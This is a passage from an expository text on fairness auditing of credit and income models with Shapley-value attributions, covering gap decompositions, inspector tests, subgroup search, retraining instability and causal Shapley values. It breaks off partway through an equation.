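Miroshnikov and colleagues therefore also use the distance as a value function. For each set of features, they find the distance between the groups when only those features contribute to the score, and then apply the Shapley formula. In the opening example, neither feature alone separates the groups and both together give a distance of 1, so each gets ½. The model has no interactions, but the features interact in the distance because they occur together in one group and separately in the other.

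The previous section used the same model with different groups, in which 20% of A and 40% of B had late payments, and 50% of A and 30% of B had high card use. The gaps in refusal rates at the three cutoffs were −2, +20 and +2 percentage points. The absolute values of these gaps add up to a distance of 0.24, of which 0.22 is to B's disadvantage. The distance would be 0.4 with late payments alone and 0.2 with card use alone, so the Shapley value of late payments is ½(0.4) + ½(0.24 − 0.2) = 0.22. The same calculation for each part of the distance gives the other entries.

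| | To B's disadvantage | To B's advantage | Total distance | First part minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +0.31 | −0.09 | 0.22 | +0.40 |
| Card use | −0.09 | +0.11 | 0.02 | −0.20 |
| Whole score | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.24 | +0.20 |

The last column always repeats the shares of the gap in averages, because its value function is the difference between the averages. The total distance by itself can hide effects that offset each other. Card use has a share of only 0.02 in the total distance, but it reduces B's disadvantage by 0.09 and increases B's advantage by 0.11.

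The distance gives the same weight to a disparity at a cutoff no lender would choose as to one at a realistic cutoff. It also changes if the analyst converts probabilities to log odds. Miroshnikov and colleagues want a measure that depends on the scale, but this means the auditor has to fix the scale before comparing models.

The average gap is often enough. Miroshnikov and colleagues report that in practice a model usually disadvantages the protected group throughout the distribution, in which case the distance equals the average gap. This happened in their test on census data, where they trained a boosted-tree model to predict high incomes from seven features, leaving out sex and "relationship", among others. The distance between women's and men's scores was 0.19, practically all to women's disadvantage. Marital status had the largest separate distance, about 0.12. Retraining the model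 without it reduced the distance between the scores to about 0.10.

That is a much larger reduction than Begley and colleagues achieved by removing the influence of sex alone, but accuracy also fell more. The model's *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, fell from 0.918 to 0.855.

### Predicting the group from the attributions

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, propose a stricter standard, which they call *equal treatment*. It requires people's attributions, taken together, to have the same distribution in both groups. Their test has four steps:

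1. Train the scoring model on one set of people.
2. Calculate the Shapley values of the scores for a second set, and train another model, the *inspector*, to predict each person's group from them.
3. Measure the inspector's AUC on a third set. Here the AUC is the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, and 0.5 is chance.
4. Test whether the AUC differs from 0.5 by more than sampling error would explain.

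If the attributions jointly have the same distribution in both groups, so does the score, because it is their sum plus a constant. The reverse is false. Suppose a model gives one point for late payments and one for high card use. In group A, 40% of people have late payments and 20% have high card use, and in group B the two rates are swapped. If the features are independent within each group, the scores have the same distribution in both groups, but the attributions do not.

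Comparing the attributions one at a time is not enough either. An appendix to the paper, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* reprints, proves that parity of the score neither implies nor follows from parity of each attribution separately. The *L* + *U* model has parity of the score without parity of each attribution. The opening example, which is essentially the case used in the proof, shows the reverse. Late payments have a Shapley value of +1 or −1 equally often in both groups, and card use has +½ or −½ equally often in both, yet the scores are 1 and 2 in one group and 0 and 3 in the other.

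This example also shows a weakness in the test. The two attributions have the same sign for everyone in group B and opposite signs for everyone in group A, so an inspector that can compare the signs will identify everyone's group perfectly. But Mougan and colleagues used logistic regression as the inspector, which adds up the weighted attributions, and in this example its AUC is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights. A result no better than chance therefore shows only that this kind of inspector did not detect a difference between the groups.

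In their first experiments, Mougan and colleagues simulated 10,000 people with three features, the third correlated with group membership. When the outcome depended on all three features, the inspector's AUC rose with the correlation, as it should. When the outcome did not depend on the third feature, the AUC stayed near 0.5, although an inspector trained on the features instead of the attributions could still identify the groups. The attributions are therefore a better basis for the test, because a test on the features would give a false alarm about a feature the model hardly uses.

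They then compared pairs of racial groups in a model of incomes from the American Community Survey, a large census survey. Inspectors that used the attributions had higher AUCs than those that used only the score. Education helped most to identify the groups, and working hours helped less. A person's attributions can be added up to get the score, so they always contain at least as much information about the group as the score does. The higher AUCs are therefore not in themselves evidence of more discrimination.

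The "equal treatment" test measures less than its name suggests. Mougan and colleagues illustrate the idea with blind review, in which reviewers judge scientific papers on quality without knowing the author's country. But if one country's papers were better on average, quality would contribute differently to the two countries' scores, and even blind reviewers would fail the test. Similarly, a credit model that uses late payments will fail whenever late payments are more common in one group, even if the records are accurate and the feature is legitimate. A failure is a reason to find out which features differ between the groups and why.

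Statistical significance also depends on sample size. With 10,000 people in each group, an AUC of 0.51 is already significant at the 5% level, though an inspector with that AUC barely separates the groups. With 100 in each group, the AUC has to reach about 0.58. An auditor should therefore report the AUC as well as the test result.

The test does not require data on who repaid. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) recommends it for checking a model's predictions before anyone acts on them, when there are no outcomes to compare them with.

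### Two-stage Shapley values

The method of Amri-Jouidel and colleagues does need outcomes, at least for error rates, but it attaches a confidence interval to each feature's share of a gap. In the first stage, the players in the Shapley calculation are the groups. The value function is a measure such as the true positive rate, divided by the rate a random classifier would achieve. With two groups, men and women, the Shapley values are

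$$\phi_{\text{men}} = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{all}) + v(\text{men}) - v(\text{women})\bigr], \qquad \phi_{\text{women}} = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{all}) + v(\text{women}) - v(\text{men})\bigr]$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves *v*(men) − *v*(women), the difference in the measure between the two groups. With only two groups, the first stage therefore adds nothing to an ordinary comparison of rates, and its significance test is the standard test for two proportions.

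In the second stage, Amri-Jouidel and colleagues divide each group's value among the features. They repeat the first stage with every subset of the features, count the value as zero when there are none, and apply the Shapley formula. Feature *k*'s share of the gap is the difference between its contributions to the two groups' values, $C_{\text{men}}^k - C_{\text{women}}^k$. By additivity, this is the same as dividing the gap directly. To test whether the share differs from zero, they calculate

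$$z_k = \frac{C_{\text{men}}^k - C_{\text{women}}^k}{\sqrt{\hat V_{\text{men}} + \hat V_{\text{women}} - 2\,\widehat{\text{Cov}}}}$$

where the terms under the root are the estimated variances of the two contributions and their covariance. In large samples, a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The covariance matters because both groups' values use the same people.

They applied the method to census data, with a combination of five classifiers that used age, education, working hours and marital status to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The first-stage gap was 0.482, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.407 to 0.557. Multiplying this gap by a random classifier's rate of 0.5 gives a difference in true positive rates of about 24 percentage points. Given that the data contained 2,862 high-earning men and 501 high-earning women, the classifier recognised about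 84% of these men and 60% of these women.

The table shows the published shares converted to percentage points. The last two columns split each group's own rate and are calculated from the published contributions and the numbers of high earners.

| | Share of the gap (95% interval) | Men's rate | Women's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | +21.5 (18.3 to 24.7) | 24.1 | 2.6 |
| Working hours | +14.0 (10.9 to 17.2) | 13.8 | −0.2 |
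| Education | +3.4 (−1.8 to 8.5) | 15.2 | 11.9 |
| Marital status | −14.8 (−22.0 to −7.6) | 31.1 | 45.9 |
| **Total** | **+24.1** | **84.2** | **60.2** |

Age and working hours helped the classifier recognise high-earning men but barely helped it recognise high-earning women, and these two features account for more than the whole gap. Marital status helped with both groups, but more with women, so it narrowed the gap. Education's share of the gap is not statistically significant.

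The last two columns are needed because the published contributions are easy to misread. The formula for the women's value subtracts half of the men's rate, so a feature that helps men a great deal can get a negative contribution for women even if it also helps women a little. Age's contribution of −0.006 to the women's value therefore does not show that age lowered women's true positive rate. A regulator who wants to know whether removing a feature would help women or only hurt men needs its effect on each group's own rate.

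The result for marital status seems to contradict the experiments in which it was a major cause of the gap between women's and men's predicted incomes. Those experiments compared all women with all men, whereas this one compares only women and men who actually earned more than $50,000. Restricting a comparison in this way can reverse a feature's share. The experiments also used different models and sets of features.

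Pelegrina, Siraj and colleagues had already divided gaps of this kind among the features in *Explaining contributions of features towards unfairness in classifiers* (2024), also starting from differences such as the one between men's and women's true positive rates. For two groups, the second stage is therefore mainly their idea in another form, and the statistical test is the more important addition. According to Amri-Jouidel and colleagues, Pelegrina and colleagues found that proxies for gender such as marital status were the main source of unfairness. The new results add age and working hours and give marital status the opposite sign.

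To check whether their conclusions depended on the Shapley formula, Amri-Jouidel and colleagues repeated the second stage with four other rules that satisfy efficiency, symmetry and linearity. They count a feature as contributing to the gap if at least three of the five rules give a significant result. Age and working hours were significant under all five rules, marital status under four and education under one. This agreement is weaker evidence than five independent tests would provide, because every rule used the same classifier and the same people, and one rule is the average of two others. The sizes of the contributions also varied widely between rules, with age's share ranging from 0.131 to 0.817 in the original units.

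The variance formula took about eight minutes for all five rules together, while repeatedly resampling the test data took between 78 and 99 minutes for each rule. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues conclude that the two approaches agree closely, but the intervals for education differ. They attribute the discrepancies under two of the rules mainly to the small number of high-earning women. Under a third rule, the formula's interval runs from −0.025 to 0.178, while the resampling interval runs from 0.020 to 0.133 and so excludes zero. Both approaches treat the trained classifier as fixed, so their intervals omit the variation from retraining.

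They also applied the method after a correction for equalised odds. The gap fell from 0.482 to 0.047 and was no longer significant, nor was any feature's share of it. The published totals imply that women's true positive rate rose from about 60% to 66% and men's fell from about 84% to 69%. Most of the narrowing therefore came from the classifier recognising fewer high-earning men, which the size of the gap alone would not show.

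### Searching for affected subgroups

All these methods start from groups the auditor has chosen, and a model can look fair for each group but unfair for their combinations. Suppose a lender refuses 40% of black men and white women but only 10% of white men and black women, and the four groups are the same size. It then refuses 25% of men, of women, of black applicants and of white applicants. Kearns and colleagues named this *fairness gerrymandering* in 2018.

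DivExplorer (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) searches for such subgroups automatically. It lists every combination of traits, such as "under 25 and renting", that at least a chosen proportion of people share, and calculates how far each subgroup's error rate deviates from the overall rate. It then uses the Shapley formula to divide the deviation among the subgroup's defining traits.

In an invented example, a lender wrongly refuses 10% of all creditworthy applicants, 14% of those under 25, 11% of those who rent, and 24% of those who are both. The rate for young renters is 14 percentage points above the overall rate. Shapley values attribute ½(4) + ½(14 − 1) = 8.5 points of this gap to being under 25 and ½(1) + ½(14 − 4) = 5.5 points to renting. The rate for all renters is only 1 point above the overall rate, so most of renting's share comes from its combination with being under 25.

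The calculation needs only a file of decisions and outcomes. It works like cohort Shapley, with a subgroup's error rate in place of one person's score, so it too can give a large attribution to a trait the model never used. On the COMPAS data, one of the subgroups with the largest excess of false positives was black men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior crimes. An auditor who examined race, sex, age and criminal record separately could easily have missed the size of this excess.

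In *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (2023), Chang, Fishman and Neel define a *feature importance disparity* as the difference between a feature's importance in a subgroup and its importance in the whole population. There can be far too many subgroups to check one by one, so they use an optimisation method to find the subgroup with the largest disparity for each feature. On four datasets and with four measures of importance, including SHAP and LIME, they found subgroups with large disparities, which often also had problems on standard fairness measures.

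A large disparity can also be harmless. In the 2*L* + *U* model, a late payment changes everyone's score by two points. But if half of one subgroup have late payments and almost nobody in another does, late payments will account for much more of the variation in the first subgroup's scores. An auditor can use the disparity to decide which data to inspect, but still has to check the error rates to see whether anyone is worse off.

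Searching many subgroups produces false alarms. With six features of four values each, there are 1,544 subgroups defined by one, two or three traits. If the model's true error rate were the same in all of them, a test at the 5% level would still flag about 77. The usual safeguard, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For a subgroup of 100 creditworthy people and an overall false positive rate of 10%, this raises the deviation needed for significance from about 6 percentage points to more than 12. Because these subgroups overlap, the correction is stricter than necessary, and it can miss real problems in small groups.

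The thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* addresses the related problem of noise within each small group. A fixed limit, such as the 80% rule, often flags chance differences in small groups and misses real ones in large groups. The thesis proposes using a conventional large-sample test for large groups and a Bayesian test for small ones, and reporting the smallest disparity detectable in a group of a given size. An auditor can then tell whether a group shows no disparity or is too small for one to be detected.

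The largest measured deviation among 1,544 subgroups is probably due in part to chance, so it is likely to exceed that subgroup's true deviation. An auditor with enough records can search for subgroups in one half of the data and test only the few worst in the other half. Testing five subgroups instead of 1,544 raises the corrected significance level from about 0.003% to 1%, and the new estimates do not carry over the chance error from the search.

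## Retraining a model can reorder its features

An attribution describes one trained model. If a lender retrains the model, the new version can be just as accurate, but the attribution may identify a different main reason for refusing the same applicant. This happens most easily when two features carry almost the same information.

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers with two yes/no features: whether the borrower's card balance was high this month and whether it was high last month.

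| High balance | Borrowers | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Both months | 490 | 147 |
| This month only | 10 | 3 |
| Last month only | 10 | 2 |
| Neither month | 490 | 49 |

A boosted-tree model begins with the split that best separates defaulters from other borrowers. Splitting on this month's balance gives default rates of 30.0% and 10.2%. Splitting on last month's gives 29.8% and 10.4%, so the first tree uses this month's. Each later tree fits the errors that remain. If the model uses the first tree's predictions in full, the average remaining error differs by only 0.4 percentage points between people with high and low balances last month, so splitting on that feature would barely reduce the errors.

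If the 3 and the 2 in the table were swapped, training would produce a second tree that uses last month's balance instead of this month's. The two trees give the same score to 980 of the 1,000 borrowers. But for someone with a high balance in both months, the marginal Shapley values are +9.9 points for this month's balance and 0 for last month's under the first tree, and the reverse under the second. Conditional values, which account for the correlation between the balances, would be +5.1 and +4.8 under the first tree, so the order would still reverse under the second, but the shares would hardly change.

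Boosting usually adds only part of each tree's predictions, often a tenth, so later trees have more chances to use the second feature. If one-split trees were added until neither feature could improve the fit, a high balance this month would add 15 points and a high balance last month would add 5. Exchanging the counts would swap these values. Moving a single default from one group to the other therefore changes which feature looks three times as important as the other. Even the same records can produce both results, because many boosted-tree models train each tree on a random part of the data that changes with the random seed.

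### Sets of equally good models

Leo Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect* in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of an event. A *Rashomon set* contains every model of a given type whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) proposed reporting a feature's importance as a range, from the good model that relies on it least to the one that relies on it most. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) keeps each good model's feature importances together. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) showed that neural networks can make the same predictions but have inconsistent attributions.

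*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) looks for statements that hold across all models that fit well. In one example, the researchers fitted their own models to COMPAS scores and compared two defendants, one of whom was black and had a high risk score. In the best-fitting models, race contributed to the difference between their scores. In some models that fitted slightly worse, race had a negative share, while the share for being 22 years old stayed positive.

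### Faithful, stable and complete

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn the disagreement between good models into a theorem. They consider rankings of features by overall importance, such as the mean absolute Shapley value. A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance. It is *stable* if it stays the same for every retrained model, and *complete* if it puts every pair of features in some order. (This has nothing to do with the other meaning of "complete", that the shares add up.)

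For the proof, suppose this month's balance is more important than last month's in one good model and less important in another. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say this month's. If the ranking is also stable, it has the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second.

This argument assumes only that two models rank the features differently, whatever the type of model, the data or the attribution method. Caraker and colleagues also checked it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. But the conclusion follows almost immediately from the premise, since one fixed order can't match two conflicting ones.

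To show that such models must exist, Caraker and colleagues assume the two features are interchangeable. Swapping them would not change their relationship to the outcome or the other features, and the training procedure treats them alike. Each order then has a probability of one half, apart from exact ties. Real features are rarely interchangeable, so the theorem does not show how often retraining reverses their order.

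The size of the imbalance in boosted trees depends on stronger assumptions. Caraker and colleagues assume that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits that use it. They also assume that once the model has used one feature, the other competes only with the part of its variance that the first cannot predict. With a correlation of ρ, that part is 1 − ρ², and the ratio of the first feature's importance to the second's is

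$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

If ρ = 0.9, the ratio is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, so the first feature gets 84 of every 100 splits on the pair and the second gets 16. The ratios they measured in simulations were mostly very different:

| | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Trees with one split | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
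| Trees of depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Trees of depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

Caraker and colleagues call the formula an order-of-magnitude prediction, and at a correlation of 0.95 its result is four to eight times too high. One reason may be that later trees partly offset the first feature's lead. After a tree has used this month's balance, the remaining errors are often more closely related to last month's, so later trees tend to split on last month's balance. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, nevertheless reports that the leading feature's share of importance grew as a single model added more trees.

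### How often the order changes

Caraker and colleagues used XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree package, to train 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. The *flip rate* of a pair of features is the share of models that rank the two in the less common order, so it cannot exceed 50%. The study counted a dataset as unstable if any pair with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%. By that standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

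One pair is enough for a dataset to count, even if neither feature has much effect on any score. Caraker and colleagues consider 68% a conservative lower bound, because a test with 20 models would miss about two thirds of the pairs with a true flip rate of 10%. But pairs can also cross the threshold wrongly. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing it, and among 20 independent pairs of this kind, there is a 79% chance that at least one does. The survey is good evidence that retraining commonly changes the order of some features, but it does not measure how often the main reason for a decision changes.

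Their two credit examples come closer to that question, but their results differ greatly. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications, five of the eight features were correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on which of 25 models the lender used. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which a notice could cover with a single reason. On 32,581 real LendingClub loans, three pairs of features were correlated but none was unstable. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, so retraining did not reverse their order.

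Some apparent instability comes from the explanation method. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) warns that stability tests often mix differences between models with the random error of estimators such as KernelSHAP. Caraker and colleagues separated the two for neural networks trained on tumour measurements. When they explained one network 20 times, 11% of feature pairs had flip rates above 10%, compared with 87% when they explained 20 different networks.

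Other researchers have found that the top of the ranking is often fairly stable. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts. Credit limit ranked first in 96 of them and second in the other four. The amount of the latest payment was among the top four features in 78 models. Lower down the list of 79 features, one indicator of repayment status took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

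Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, found the same pattern in models that predict whether medical supplies travel by air. After retraining, two kinds of tree model usually kept at least four of their top five features, while the order of the unimportant features changed more. Different kinds of model, with accuracies between 83% and 87%, shared only about three of their top five.

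*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models with identical predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP values was below 0.5, mainly when the models were of different types. The paper also argues that the SHAP values of tree models with the same predictions come to agree as the data grow, which seems to contradict the theorem.

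Both can be right. Suppose the lender had a million borrowers in the same proportions as before, and the two balances truly mattered equally. Once the model had enough small trees, its estimated effects for the two balances would usually be within a point of each other. Retraining could still reverse their order, but this would hardly matter. More data would not help if the two balances were always identical.

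### When two fairness audits disagree

Caraker and colleagues apply their theorem to audits that check whether a model relies more on a proxy, such as postcode, than on an ordinary feature, such as income. Their result holds only when the two features are collinear, their average importance over retrained models is nearly equal, and the auditor examines only one model. The audit then ranks the proxy higher with a probability close to one half, and audits of two separately trained models disagree about half the time.

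Near-equality is essential. If Δ is the gap between the two average importances and σ is the standard deviation of the difference from model to model, the chance that one model reverses the average order is roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 50% when the gap is zero, 31% when it is half a standard deviation, 16% at one and 2% at two. As written, the theorem's condition allows a gap of well over one standard deviation, at which the audit is far from a coin toss. The paper's summary, that such audits are "provably unreliable under collinearity", is too broad.

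Two audits can disagree and both be correct, because one model may rely on postcode and the other on income. A regulator investigating past refusals should examine the model the lender actually used, regardless of what another seed would have produced. The theorem matters more when a regulator wants to draw a conclusion about a lender's training procedure, or when the lender retrains its model after passing an audit.

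### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues recommend the following procedure:

1. Find the pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5.
2. Train five models with different seeds, and calculate every feature's mean absolute Shapley value in each.
3. For each pair, take the difference between the two features' values in every model and calculate
$$Z = \frac{|\bar d|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$
where $\bar d$ is the average difference, *s* is its standard deviation and *M* is the number of models.
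4. If *Z* is below 1.96 for any pair, train more models, for a total of at least 25.
5. Average each feature's values over all the models, and report a tie for any pair that still has no clear order.

If the differences in five models are +6, −5, +4, −3 and +3, the average is 1, the standard deviation is 4.7 and *Z* is about 0.5, so the order is unsettled. Differences of 4, 5, 6, 5 and 5 give a *Z* of about 16. (There is also a quicker check on a single boosted-tree model, which compares how often its trees use each feature, but it found only 27% of the unstable pairs in the tumour data.)

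A pair that passes the test can still change order often, because the test shows whether the average difference is real, not whether individual models agree. By the paper's formula, a pair that just reaches 1.96 has a flip rate of about 19% with five models and about 35% with 25. The paper suggests a limit of about 2.5%. A lender should therefore report the flip rate as well as the test result.

*Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) tested averaging over equally good models and concluded that consistent explanations remained an open problem. DASH, a later version by Caraker and colleagues, trains 200 models with varied settings, discards the less accurate ones, and averages the attributions of up to 30 that use the features differently.

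The variety may not be necessary. In the companion paper's simulations with a correlation of 0.9, DASH and plain averaging over seeds both scored about 0.98 for stability, where 1 means identical rankings, and a single model scored 0.96. On the tumour data, however, DASH scored 0.93, plain averaging 0.86 and a single model 0.38.

Ranking a close pair of features consistently requires averaging over many models. For two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98, averages over 25 models still had a flip rate of 30%, and Caraker and colleagues calculate that reducing it to 5% would take about 120 models.

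### What an average cannot tell a refused applicant

Averaging attributions over many retrained models can misdescribe the one model that scored a refused applicant. In the card-balance example, the average might give each month's balance about +5 points even if the lender's model used only this month's. If last month's balance were wrong in the applicant's file, the average would suggest that correcting it could help, but the correction would not change the score.

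Caraker and colleagues propose a notice that gives income and debt-to-income ratio jointly as the main risk factors, which they say complies with American law. That is doubtful if the lender's model used only one of them, because the reasons must be factors the creditor actually considered or scored. They recognise that explaining one model differs from explaining all the models that perform well. For a single model, they recommend reporting its own Shapley values with a warning that the order of the features may change.

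An average of attributions across retrained models is more useful as advice about the next application, which a retrained model may score. A feature that matters in most of those models is safer to improve.

For the notice, grouping the near-duplicate features is simpler. The two balances together get +9.9 points under either of the first two trees, so the lender could give "high card balances" as the reason without training more models.

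A lender could also make its decisions with the average score of all the models. Averaging an applicant's signed shares over the models would then, by additivity, give exactly the shares of the score that led to the refusal, provided every attribution used the same reference and scale. Scoring an applicant would take 25 model runs instead of one, which is little extra computation for a loan decision.

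## What attributions can and cannot say about causes and proxies

When an ordinary Shapley value assigns income a large share of the gap between women's and men's scores, it supports the conclusion that the model uses income. Readers may also conclude that income carries information about sex, or that being a woman raises the score by lowering income, but the Shapley value supports neither conclusion.

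In an invented example, a lender's model adds 10 points of risk for a low income and uses no other input. The causal diagram is sex → occupation → income → score, with a second arrow directly from sex to income because women in this example earn less than men in the same occupation. Half of the applicants are women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| In a low-paid occupation | 20% | 60% |
| Low income, among people in low-paid occupations | 60% | 80% |
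| Low income, among people in other occupations | 10% | 30% |
| Low income, overall | 20% | 60% |
| Average score | 2 | 6 |

A woman with a low-paid occupation and a low income scores 10, which is 6 points above the overall average of 4. Her marginal Shapley values are 6 for income and 0 for both occupation and sex, which correctly reflects that the model uses only income.

Income also carries information about sex, since 75% of the applicants with low incomes are women. Anyone can see this in the records without running the model, and it would still be true if the model ignored income.

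The causal claim depends on the arrows in the causal diagram, which are in neither the records nor the model. Suppose sex had no effect on anyone's occupation or pay, but the lender's advertising mostly reached badly paid women and well-paid men. The records and every Shapley value could be the same as if sex did have an effect, much as misreported and truly lower incomes looked alike in Lundberg's simulation. Ending unequal pay would narrow the gap only if unequal pay had caused it; if advertising had caused it, the lender would have to reach different applicants.

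### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, build the causal diagram into the value function:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

Here *do* means setting the features in *S* from outside, as an experimenter would. The calculation has four steps:

1. Start from the average score, with no features known.
2. Set one feature to the applicant's value. Let the features it affects respond, and leave its own causes alone.
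3. Credit the feature with the change in the average score.
4. Continue until every feature is set, then average the credits over all orders.

If an experimenter put everyone in a low-paid occupation, half of them would still be women, so 70% would have low incomes and the average score would be 7. Among people who actually have low-paid occupations, 75% are women and the average is 7.5. Conditional Shapley values use 7.5, which includes the effect of sex on pay. Causal Shapley values use 7, because changing someone's occupation does not change their sex.

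| Shares of the applicant's 6 points | Sex | Occupation | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Conditional | 0.75 | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| Causal | 0.83 | 1.33 | 3.83 |
| Causal, if occupation does not affect income | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Heskes and colleagues also split each share into a direct effect, from putting the feature's value into the model, and an indirect effect, from how other features change in response. In the example, income's share is entirely direct, and the shares for sex and occupation are entirely indirect. Marginal values contain only direct effects.

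Marginal and causal Shapley values gave different explanations for a model of real bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13°C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted roughly 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. Marginal values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based almost entirely on temperature. Causal values also gave credit to the season, since 13°C is cool for October and mild for December.

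This is a better account of why rentals vary. But causal values, like conditional ones, are unsuitable for refusal notices because they assign credit to features the model never used, such as occupation in the lending example.

Analysts rarely know the full causal diagram, so Heskes and colleagues propose a method that does not require it. The analyst sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and states whether the features within each group are correlated because they share an unrecorded cause or because they influence one another. Setting one feature changes the others in its group only in the second case. The *shapr* (2025) package for R and Python requires the same information.

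Marginal and conditional Shapley values are special cases of causal Shapley values. When all the features form one group, causal values equal marginal values if unrecorded causes account for all the correlation between features, and they equal conditional values if the features' influence on one another accounts for all of it.

The last row of the table shows how much a wrong diagram can change an attribution. Under the assumption in that row, low-paid occupations and low incomes go together only because an unrecorded factor, such as education, affects both. Occupation's share then falls from 1.33 to 0, although the model and the records are the same.

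Heskes and colleagues compare four causal diagrams for two features. The model's output is $\beta x_2$, and $x_2$ averages $\alpha x_1$ among people with a given $x_1$. The causal Shapley value of $x_1$ is $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ if $x_1$ affects $x_2$ or if each affects the other. It is zero if $x_2$ affects $x_1$ or if the two share an unrecorded cause. All four diagrams fit the same data, so an analyst needs an experiment or outside knowledge to choose among them.

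### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional value function and change the weights on the orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{features up to and including } i) - v(\text{features before } i)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over the orders *π*, and the weights *w*(*π*) add up to 1. Equal weights give ordinary Shapley values. If the weights are unequal, the attributions no longer have to satisfy the symmetry axiom, but they still satisfy the other three. To credit root causes, an analyst uses only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. In the lending example, the only such order is sex, occupation, income. Adding the features in that order raises the expected score from 4 to 6, then to 8, then to 10, so each feature gets 2 points.

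The analyst can also put effects before causes, which favours immediate causes and gives income all 6 points. Both answers assume the same diagram, so knowing the causes does not determine how to divide the credit.

Frye and colleagues tested root-cause ordering on a neural network that predicted incomes from census data, putting age, sex, native country and race before all other features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, equivalent to about 3% of the model's accuracy, because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

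The method requires less causal knowledge than causal Shapley values, but it also reveals less about causes. Because it uses conditional averages, the feature that comes first gets credit for all its correlations, whatever their cause. Sex would still get 2 points if advertising produced the gap in the lending example, and occupation would still get 2 points if it came before income but had no effect on it.

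Asymmetric values can also change suddenly when an analyst adds an arrow to the causal graph. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes/no features is present. When the output is 1, each feature has an ordinary share of ¼. If the analyst declares that the first feature affects the second, even with zero strength, the asymmetric shares are 0 and ½. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal relationships negate the method's benefit, and they want an expert to check the relationships first.

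### Dividing a gap by causal paths

In the lending example, marginal Shapley values attribute the whole 4-point gap between women and men to income. They do not distinguish unequal pay from the difference in occupations, even though the two have different remedies. *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (Pan, Cui and colleagues, 2021) therefore divides a gap among paths instead of features. The method first finds every path in the diagram that can carry a correlation between the protected attribute and the score, then applies a Shapley calculation with those paths as the players.

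If women had men's pay within each occupation, 40% of them would have low incomes instead of 60%, and the gap would fall from 4 points to 2. If they had men's occupations but kept women's pay, the result would be the same. Occupation and pay within occupations therefore each account for 2 points of the gap.

The paths need not follow the direction of the arrows. If region affects both ethnicity and income, the path ethnicity ← region → income → score produces a gap between ethnic groups even though ethnicity causes nothing along it. Pan and colleagues include such paths because otherwise the shares would not add up to the whole gap. They leave out paths with a *collider*, a feature that two neighbouring arrows on the path both point to, because two causes of the same feature can be independent of each other.

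The method works even if the direction of some arrows in the diagram is unknown, but the diagram must still connect the right features. It also assumes *faithfulness*, meaning that two features are independent only when the diagram implies it. That assumption fails if two effects cancel exactly.

Some errors in the diagram can be found by checking the data. An analyst who left out the arrow from sex to income would attribute all 4 points to occupation, but could catch the mistake by comparing women's and men's incomes within each occupation. An unrecorded cause is harder to detect. If education determined both occupation and income but was not recorded, 2 points would appear to come through occupation, but moving women into better-paid occupations would not narrow the gap.

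### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, divide a gap into three parts. The *direct* effect comes from using the protected attribute itself. The *indirect* effect comes through *mediators*, which are features that the attribute affects. The *spurious* effect comes from common causes of the attribute and the decision. For groups A and B, mediators *w* and common causes *z*, the parts are

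$$\begin{aligned}
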